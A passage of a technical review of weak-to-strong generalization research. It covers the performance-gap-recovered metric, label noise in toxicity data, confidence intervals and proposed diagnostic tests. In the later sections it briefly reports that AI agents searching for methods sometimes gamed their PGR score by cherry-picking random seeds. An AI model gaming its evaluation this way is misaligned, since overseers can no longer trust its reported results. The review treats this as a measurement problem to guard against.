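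PGR compares each student with its own supervisor, and voting helped the supervisor more than the student. The student's gain over its supervisor shrank by 8%, while the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling shrank by only 4%, which lowered PGR. Measured against the original supervisor, the second student would have a PGR of 0.029 / 0.138 = 0.21. That figure better shows whether voting produced a better student, while 0.174 measures how far the student got beyond its training labels.

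Both comparisons are weak evidence. The student improved by only 0.004, and the paper reports no repeated runs. Rounding the scores to three decimal places is enough to reverse the order of the two PGRs.

### Harmlessness as judged by GPT-4o

Jeon and colleagues trained supervisors on the crowd workers' choices in HH-RLHF, with which Anthropic's researchers often disagreed. The supervisors then predicted which replies people would prefer in new comparisons. The student trained on these predictions, and the ceiling model trained on the actual human choices. GPT-4o, rather than human annotators, then judged the models' replies to 1,000 prompts.

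Human disagreement can therefore affect this result only through training. Random errors by the crowd workers would make both the supervisor and the ceiling worse. According to Dong and colleagues' theory, such errors tend to raise PGR, so they are unlikely to explain the low figure of 0.23. A preference shared among the workers, such as one for polite refusals, could matter more. Its effect would depend on whether GPT-4o's judgments also favored those replies.

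The same study offers a way to see how much recovery these labels allow. It tests a method called RAVEN, which uses three supervisors trained from different random starting points. In its general form, the student begins with examples on which the supervisors all agree. It then trains on everything and adjusts how much weight to give each supervisor as it goes. These are the results when supervisors and students both trained on harmlessness data:

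| Method | Win rate according to GPT-4o | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 61.49% | 0.23 |
| Three supervisors, equal weights | 61.43% | 0.22 |
| Three supervisors, Bayesian combination | 62.83% | 0.42 |
| RAVEN | 63.60% | 0.53 |

Every row has the same human labels, judge, supervisor score and ceiling score. A change in method more than doubled PGR, so label quality can't have limited recovery to 0.23.

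Equal weighting should remove some of the errors that only one supervisor makes, yet it did not help. The three supervisors may have made largely the same mistakes, as Nanda and colleagues' nine toxicity models did. RAVEN may have found the more reliable supervisor. In the study's image experiments, at least, the supervisor with the largest weight was usually the most accurate.

A second experiment used supervisors trained on judgments of helpfulness and students trained on harmlessness. Ordinary training still gave a PGR of 0.22, and RAVEN reached 0.59, even though the supervisors had learned a different task. These students had three times as many training examples, which probably raised recovery. The paper also reports the same supervisor win rate, 59.82%, in both experiments. An identical figure is surprising for supervisors trained separately on different data, and it makes the two experiments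 harder to compare.

All these figures are based on small differences. In the first experiment, the student's lead with one supervisor was 1.67 percentage points, or about 17 extra wins per 1,000 prompts. The sampling error in a single win rate based on 1,000 prompts is about as large.

### Keeping the labels and changing the student

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that the student's pretraining greatly affects the results. We would expect it to have little effect if label noise were the main cause of poor results. They took 154 saved versions of the model Pythia, from throughout its pretraining, and 317 versions of another model, OLMo. They trained each version on labels from a smaller model in the same family and repeated the training with five random seeds.

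The experiments used two preference datasets: the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and a harmlessness dataset called CAI-Harmless. Students from the earliest stages of pretraining failed to beat their supervisors. Students from later stages did better and eventually beat their supervisors, after which the scores levelled off and fluctuated. The task labels stayed the same, so they can't explain the improvement.

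Yao and colleagues connect it to how clearly the student's internal features separate good replies from bad ones, which they measured with a linear probe. For Pythia on CAI-Harmless, the probe's accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' results. But the students were also linear classifiers on a frozen model, so a probe trained on reference labels is close to being the strong ceiling. The correlation therefore mainly shows that student and ceiling improve together, not that later students recovered a larger share of the gap.

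Burns and colleagues also used probes trained on reference labels to test how well a student represents the right concept internally. On a group of ordinary language tasks, these probes averaged 72% accuracy on the original large model and 78% after it had trained on weak labels. The second figure was noticeably better than the accuracy of the student's own answers and not far below the 82% from full training on reference labels. So a student can represent the right concept fairly well and still answer too much like its supervisor. If that also happened on toxicity data, PGR would be low even though the student had a fairly good representation of toxicity after training on weak labels.

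It is unclear whether people or a model chose the preferred replies in CAI-Harmless. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which uses 12,000 items from the dataset in experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia models, describes the better reply in each pair as "human-preferred". But the dataset is named after Constitutional AI, a method in which a model uses written principles to judge which reply is less harmful. If a model made the choices in this dataset, its errors are more likely to be systematic than to reflect disagreement among raters. Each pair contains only a chosen reply and a rejected one, so the data don't show how close the choice was.

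### Whether students inherit a supervisor's bias

The effect of identity-term bias on PGR depends on whether the student shares its supervisor's bias. Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a similar question in *Generalizing Trust*, using data from the 1994 US census. They used Pythia models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and measured unfairness as the difference between the shares of men and women whom a model placed in the higher income group.

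With ordinary training, the student was about as unfair as its supervisor, although it had roughly 30 times as many parameters. Training only the supervisor with a penalty for unfairness made the student fairer too. The student became fairer than its supervisor only when both were trained with the penalty. Across these experiments, unfairness fell by up to 60% and accuracy by no more than 1.5%.

On toxicity data, a bias inherited in this way would leave PGR unchanged if the ceiling shared it too. The comparison is limited, however, because income is a recorded fact. Men in the census data did earn more on average, so even a perfectly accurate model would count as unfair by this measure. A toxicity model that flags harmless comments about gay people is making errors, and a larger student might correct some of them using what it learned in pretraining, even if it reproduces a real difference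 in income.

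## Statistical tests that could separate label noise from a weak learning signal

PGRs of 0.2 on toxicity data and 0.6 on science questions may differ only by chance, because the gap between supervisor and ceiling performance is often just a few percentage points.

### What a small gap does to PGR

Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, trained the open model Llama3-8B on labels from Mistral-7B, a model of similar size. On school maths problems, the supervisor scored 11.6% and the ceiling was 12.6%. A student with ordinary training scored 9.2%, for a PGR of −2.43. A student trained with more weight on the supervisor's consistent answers scored 12.4%, for a PGR of 0.85. A difference of 3.2 percentage points in accuracy was therefore enough to move PGR from far below zero to close to 1, which is full recovery.

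On two other datasets, Guo and Yang's supervisor scored higher than the ceiling. They call PGR invalid in such cases and print a dash. The formula would have ranked worse students above better ones. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test, the supervisor scored 0.894 and the ceiling 0.891. The ordinary student scored 0.866, lower than both, and would have received a PGR of 9.3. Their best student scored 0.900 and would have received −2.

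Jeon and colleagues report an average PGR of −337.10% for one method and about 11% for others, or −3.37 and about 0.11 as fractions. The table doesn't give the accuracies behind these averages, but the same method's results elsewhere in the study suggest a cause. The student finished 3.45 points below its supervisor with one pair of models and 7.27 points below with another. The first pair has the worse PGR, −2.18 against −0.78, because the gap PGR divides by was only 1.59 points for that pair, compared with 9.32 for the other. The method failed with both pairs, but the small gap exaggerated the failure in the first.

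An average of PGRs therefore depends mostly on the tasks with the smallest gaps. Burns and colleagues report medians, which a few extreme values can't distort. EleutherAI left out its four saturated datasets and also cut some extremely low values off a graph. Leaving out tasks with no gap is reasonable, but researchers should choose a minimum gap before they see the results.

Even a simple comparison of methods can depend on how much weight the test gives to large differences. In EleutherAI's experiments, the confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets. A test that only counts wins gives a one-sided p-value of 0.013. EleutherAI's t-test gave 0.135 and its rank-based test gave 0.079, so the few losses must have been larger than most of the wins.

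Dong and colleagues define another measure that doesn't need the ceiling. It divides the error of a strong model trained on a limited set of correct labels by the student's error, so a value above 1 means that weak supervision was the better choice. A small gap can't make this ratio extreme, but random errors in the test labels bias it, although they don't change PGR. If the true errors are 0.30 and 0.20, the ratio is 1.5, and with 15% of test labels wrong it falls to 0.36 / 0.29, or 1.24.

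### Why label errors call for a larger test set

Evenly spread random errors leave PGR unbiased but make it less precise. When two models take the same test, only the items they answer differently affect the gap between them. If they differ on a share $D$ of $n$ items and the measured gap is $g$, then

$$\text{standard error of the gap} = \sqrt{\frac{D - g^2}{n}}$$

Wrong test labels shrink $g$ but don't change $D$, which depends only on the models' answers. The signal therefore gets smaller while the noise stays almost the same. The table shows how many test items are needed to put the gap five standard errors from zero if the models differ on 20% of items and the true gap is 0.10.

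| Wrong test labels | Measured gap | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 475 |
| 5% | 0.09 | about 590 |
| 15% | 0.07 | about 1,000 |
| 30% | 0.04 | 3,100 |

Five standard errors is a cautious target, but it ensures only that the denominator is safely above zero. Estimating PGR precisely takes far more items. In the usual example, the supervisor is at 0.70, the student at 0.76 and the ceiling at 0.80, which gives a PGR of 0.6. Suppose the student differs from the supervisor on 12% of items, and the student and the ceiling both differ from the supervisor on 9%. A margin of error of ±0.1 on the PGR then takes about 3,400 items if all the labels are correct and 6,900 if 15% are wrong.

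### Confidence intervals for PGR

A *paired bootstrap* estimates the uncertainty by resampling the test set:

1. For every test item, record whether the supervisor, the student and the ceiling each got it right.
2. Draw the same number of items at random, allowing repeats, and keep each item's three results together.
3. Calculate PGR on the drawn items.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

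Keeping the three results together matters because the models tend to fail on the same items. In the example with 475 items, the gap between the supervisor's and the ceiling's scores has a standard error of 0.020. Treating the two scores as independent would give 0.028.

The bootstrap becomes unreliable when the gap is small relative to its standard error. If the measured gap is two standard errors from zero, about one draw in 44 will have a negative gap, and its PGR will have the wrong sign. At five standard errors, this almost never happens.

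*Fieller's method*, named after the statistician Edgar Fieller, avoids dividing by the gap. It takes a candidate value $R$ for PGR and asks whether the student's score is compatible with

$$(1-R) \times \text{supervisor} + R \times \text{ceiling}$$

For $R = 0.5$, for example, it asks whether the student could be exactly halfway between the two. The interval contains every $R$ for which the difference is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. With 475 items, the example gives these intervals:

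| Wrong test labels | 95% interval for a PGR of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 to 0.91 |
| 15% | 0.21 to 1.13 |
| 30% | any value above about −0.8 |

The last row is correct, though it looks useless. The measured gap is just under 1.96 standard errors from zero, so the data can't rule out a gap near zero, and dividing any gain by a gap that small gives a huge number.

Neither method accounts for every source of uncertainty. Comments from the same conversation are not independent, so the bootstrap should resample whole conversations. Retraining a model also changes its scores. When Jeon and colleagues trained the same small supervisor from different random starting points to identify animals in photographs from unfamiliar cameras, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.6 points. Training all three models several times and resampling both the training runs and the test items would give a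 more complete interval.

Repeated attempts also make it tempting to keep only the best one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better weak-to-strong methods and gave them PGR scores on request. The agents sometimes gamed the score, for example by cherry-picking random seeds. If retraining alone gave PGR a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 100 runs would be about 0.13 too high on average.

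### Four tests

With enough data for usable intervals, four comparisons could help to show why recovery on toxicity data is low.

| Test | Would point to label noise | Would point to a weak learning signal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split PGR by rater agreement | PGR is low only where raters disagree | PGR is low even where nearly all raters agree | Proposed |
| Re-score all three models with a better panel | PGR rises to the level of factual tasks | PGR stays low | Proposed; done for single models |
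| Add toxicity-like errors to a clean task | Errors in the test labels lower PGR | Only errors in the training labels lower it | Partly run |
| Compare tasks with equal gaps | The difference between tasks disappears | The difference remains | Partly run |

### Splitting PGR by rater agreement

This test needs no new training or labels if the dataset records each comment's votes, but it needs many raters per comment, because four raters are often unanimous by chance. Civil Comments has about 70,000 comments with more than 50 ratings each, although raters called most of these toxic.

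Each group of comments needs its own sample size. In the earlier example, the supervisor and ceiling were 0.05 apart on clear comments and 0.20 apart on contested ones, but label errors shrank the contested gap to 0.08. If the two models differ on 10% of clear comments and 35% of contested ones, putting both gaps five standard errors from zero requires about 1,000 clear and 1,300 contested comments.

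Comments with high agreement may also be easier to learn, so a student might recover more of the gap on them even if every label were right. Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, found evidence for this on three toxicity datasets. They trained classifiers on the merged labels and recorded the probability each classifier gave the correct label, averaged over training. That average correlated with rater agreement at 0.37 to 0.45, although the classifiers never saw how the raters had voted.

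The correlation probably overstates how closely agreement and difficulty are related. If 60% of raters call a comment toxic, even a perfect model should give "toxic" a lower probability than it would for a comment that all raters call toxic. Even a correlation of 0.45 means agreement accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in difficulty, so many comments should be easy even though raters disagree, or hard even though they agree.

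A researcher could therefore compare comments of equal difficulty. Burns and colleagues graded the difficulty of items in their language tasks by how large a model had to be to get them right consistently, after training on other examples of the same task. For toxicity data, this method would need labels from large panels, since a comment can otherwise look hard only because its four raters were unusual. It would also need models other than the three in the experiment. If a researcher selected comments that the supervisor had got right, the supervisor would score 100% on them and no student could improve on it. If PGR still rises with annotator agreement among equally difficult comments, difficulty does not explain the rise.

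Another control makes the labels less reliable by taking comments with more than 50 ratings, drawing four of each comment's ratings at random, and merging those four into a new label. The comments and the models' answers stay the same, so any change in PGR must come from the labels. This shows the effect of having few raters per comment, but not the effect of a bias that all the raters share.

### Re-scoring all three models

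Goyal and colleagues have published ratings of 25,500 Civil Comments by three pools of raters, which makes this test fairly easy to run. A researcher could train a supervisor, a student and a ceiling model on other comments from the dataset, then score all three against both the original labels and the new ones.

The gap between the weak model's score and the ceiling's matters as much as PGR. If better labels widen the gap and PGR stays at 0.2, the old labels were noisy but the noise did not cause the low recovery. If the ceiling's score falls and the student's doesn't, the researcher should retrain the ceiling on the new kind of label before reporting a PGR. Scoring against each annotator pool separately would show how much the result depends on which annotators supply the labels.

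A PGR that stays low doesn't prove that the signal was weak, because the new raters may share a bias with the old ones, or bad labels may have impaired training.

### Adding toxicity-like errors to a clean task

Burns and colleagues' controlled experiments changed only the labels that their students trained on. They also added random noise to a real supervisor's labels, hoping the student would copy them less closely. It did, especially early in training, but its final performance did not improve.

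To imitate toxicity data, the errors should also enter the labels that train the supervisor and the ceiling, and the labels of the test set. There are four versions to compare:

| | Correct test labels | Test labels with errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct training labels** | Normal recovery | Effect on measurement |
| **Training labels with errors** | Effect on learning | What a toxicity study would report |

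The errors should resemble those of real raters. Some could come from simulated panels of four raters, with closer votes on items that are hard for a separate model. The link between close votes and difficulty should be about as strong as the correlations that Anand and colleagues measured. Other errors could depend on a word, such as labeling most items that contain a certain name as positive. Testing the two kinds of error separately would show which does more harm.

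If errors in the test labels alone cut PGR from 0.6 to 0.2, label noise could explain low recovery on toxicity data. The experiment can't show that it does, because real toxicity labels may have fewer such errors, or different ones.

### Comparing tasks with equal gaps

Guo and Yang's results contain a close match that they did not set out to make. With Llama2-7B as the supervisor, accuracy was 0.801 on HellaSwag and 0.790 on ETHICS-commonsense, where models judge whether a person's behaviour was acceptable. The gaps to each ceiling were similar too:

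| Student | HellaSwag gap | HellaSwag PGR | ETHICS gap | ETHICS PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 0.054 | 0.21 | 0.052 | −2.25 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.101 | 0.40 | 0.108 | −0.52 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.090 | −0.17 | 0.075 | −2.44 |

Recovery was far worse on moral judgements with every student, and neither the size of the gap nor random errors in the test labels can explain it. The students scored 6 to 19 points below their supervisor on ETHICS, and evenly spread errors would have made that shortfall look smaller.

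The training labels made a large difference. Guo and Yang put each question to the supervisor in several forms and kept the half that it answered most consistently. With the same number of training examples as before, this raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on ETHICS from 0.605 to 0.804. The test labels were the same, so most of the failure was in what the student had learned. The result may not carry over to toxicity. Some of the failure may also come from the format, because these models had to write out their answers. The table has no standard errors.

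Wen and colleagues also used one pair of models on several tasks, and chose the pair partly because its gap was large. The models judged which of two chatbot replies was better, whether maths answers were correct, and whether code worked. Most standard methods recovered only about 0.2 of the gap. Maths and code have checkable answers, so recovery can be this low without disputed labels. But Wen and colleagues deliberately made the tasks difficult, and they don't report the gap for each one.

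On the chat data, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The AI agents reached 0.97 on the same kind of held-out test. Even if gaming inflated the agents' score somewhat, errors in the test labels are very unlikely to explain why the researchers' score was so low. In a trial on a larger production model, one of the agents' methods gained only 0.5 points, which the researchers describe as within the noise. If the two models in such a comparison differed on 10% of items, it would take about 15,000 items to distinguish that gain from zero.

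A matched comparison has to account for how label errors change the measured gap. If 15% of the toxicity labels are wrong at random, a measured gap of 0.07 corresponds to a true gap of 0.10, so the toxicity task should be compared with a factual task that has a gap of 0.10. The supervisor's accuracy should also match across the two tasks. Systematic label errors could still explain any remaining difference, so a researcher would also need to re-score the models using labels from a different panel of annotators.

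### More comments or more raters?

A fixed budget can cover one rating each for many comments or several each for fewer. The next table shows four ways to divide 5,000 ratings, using the earlier mixture of 60% clear and 40% contested comments. The true PGR is 0.54. The margins assume that the models differ as often as in the confidence-interval example.

| Raters per comment | Comments | Measured gap | Gap in standard errors | Expected PGR | Margin of error |
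|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.062 | 9.9 | 0.64 | ±0.13 |
| 3 | 1,667 | 0.075 | 7.0 | 0.60 | ±0.18 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.084 | 6.0 | 0.58 | ±0.21 |
| 9 | 556 | 0.094 | 5.1 | 0.56 | ±0.25 |

For a fixed number of ratings, using more raters per comment widens the measured gap, but not by enough to offset the precision lost by rating fewer comments. Single ratings therefore give the most precise PGR, but also the most biased. With 5,000 ratings, the differences in precision and bias roughly cancel, and the four designs have similar total error. With 50,000, the margins of error shrink by about two thirds while the bias stays the same, so nine raters per comment would be the best of the four designs.

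Scoring models by squared error against the share of raters who objected removes this bias, so it is then usually better to spread the ratings over more comments.

Splitting comments by agreement requires many raters per comment, because small panels would put many contested comments in the clear group, as Ushio and colleagues' 2025 work implies. Villate-Castillo and colleagues cite a recommendation of 12 to 15 raters, which is a more sensible minimum for this purpose. One compromise is to collect one or two ratings for most of the test set and 15 or more for a random part of it. The large part gives a precise PGR, and the small part shows how much having so few ratings has biased it.
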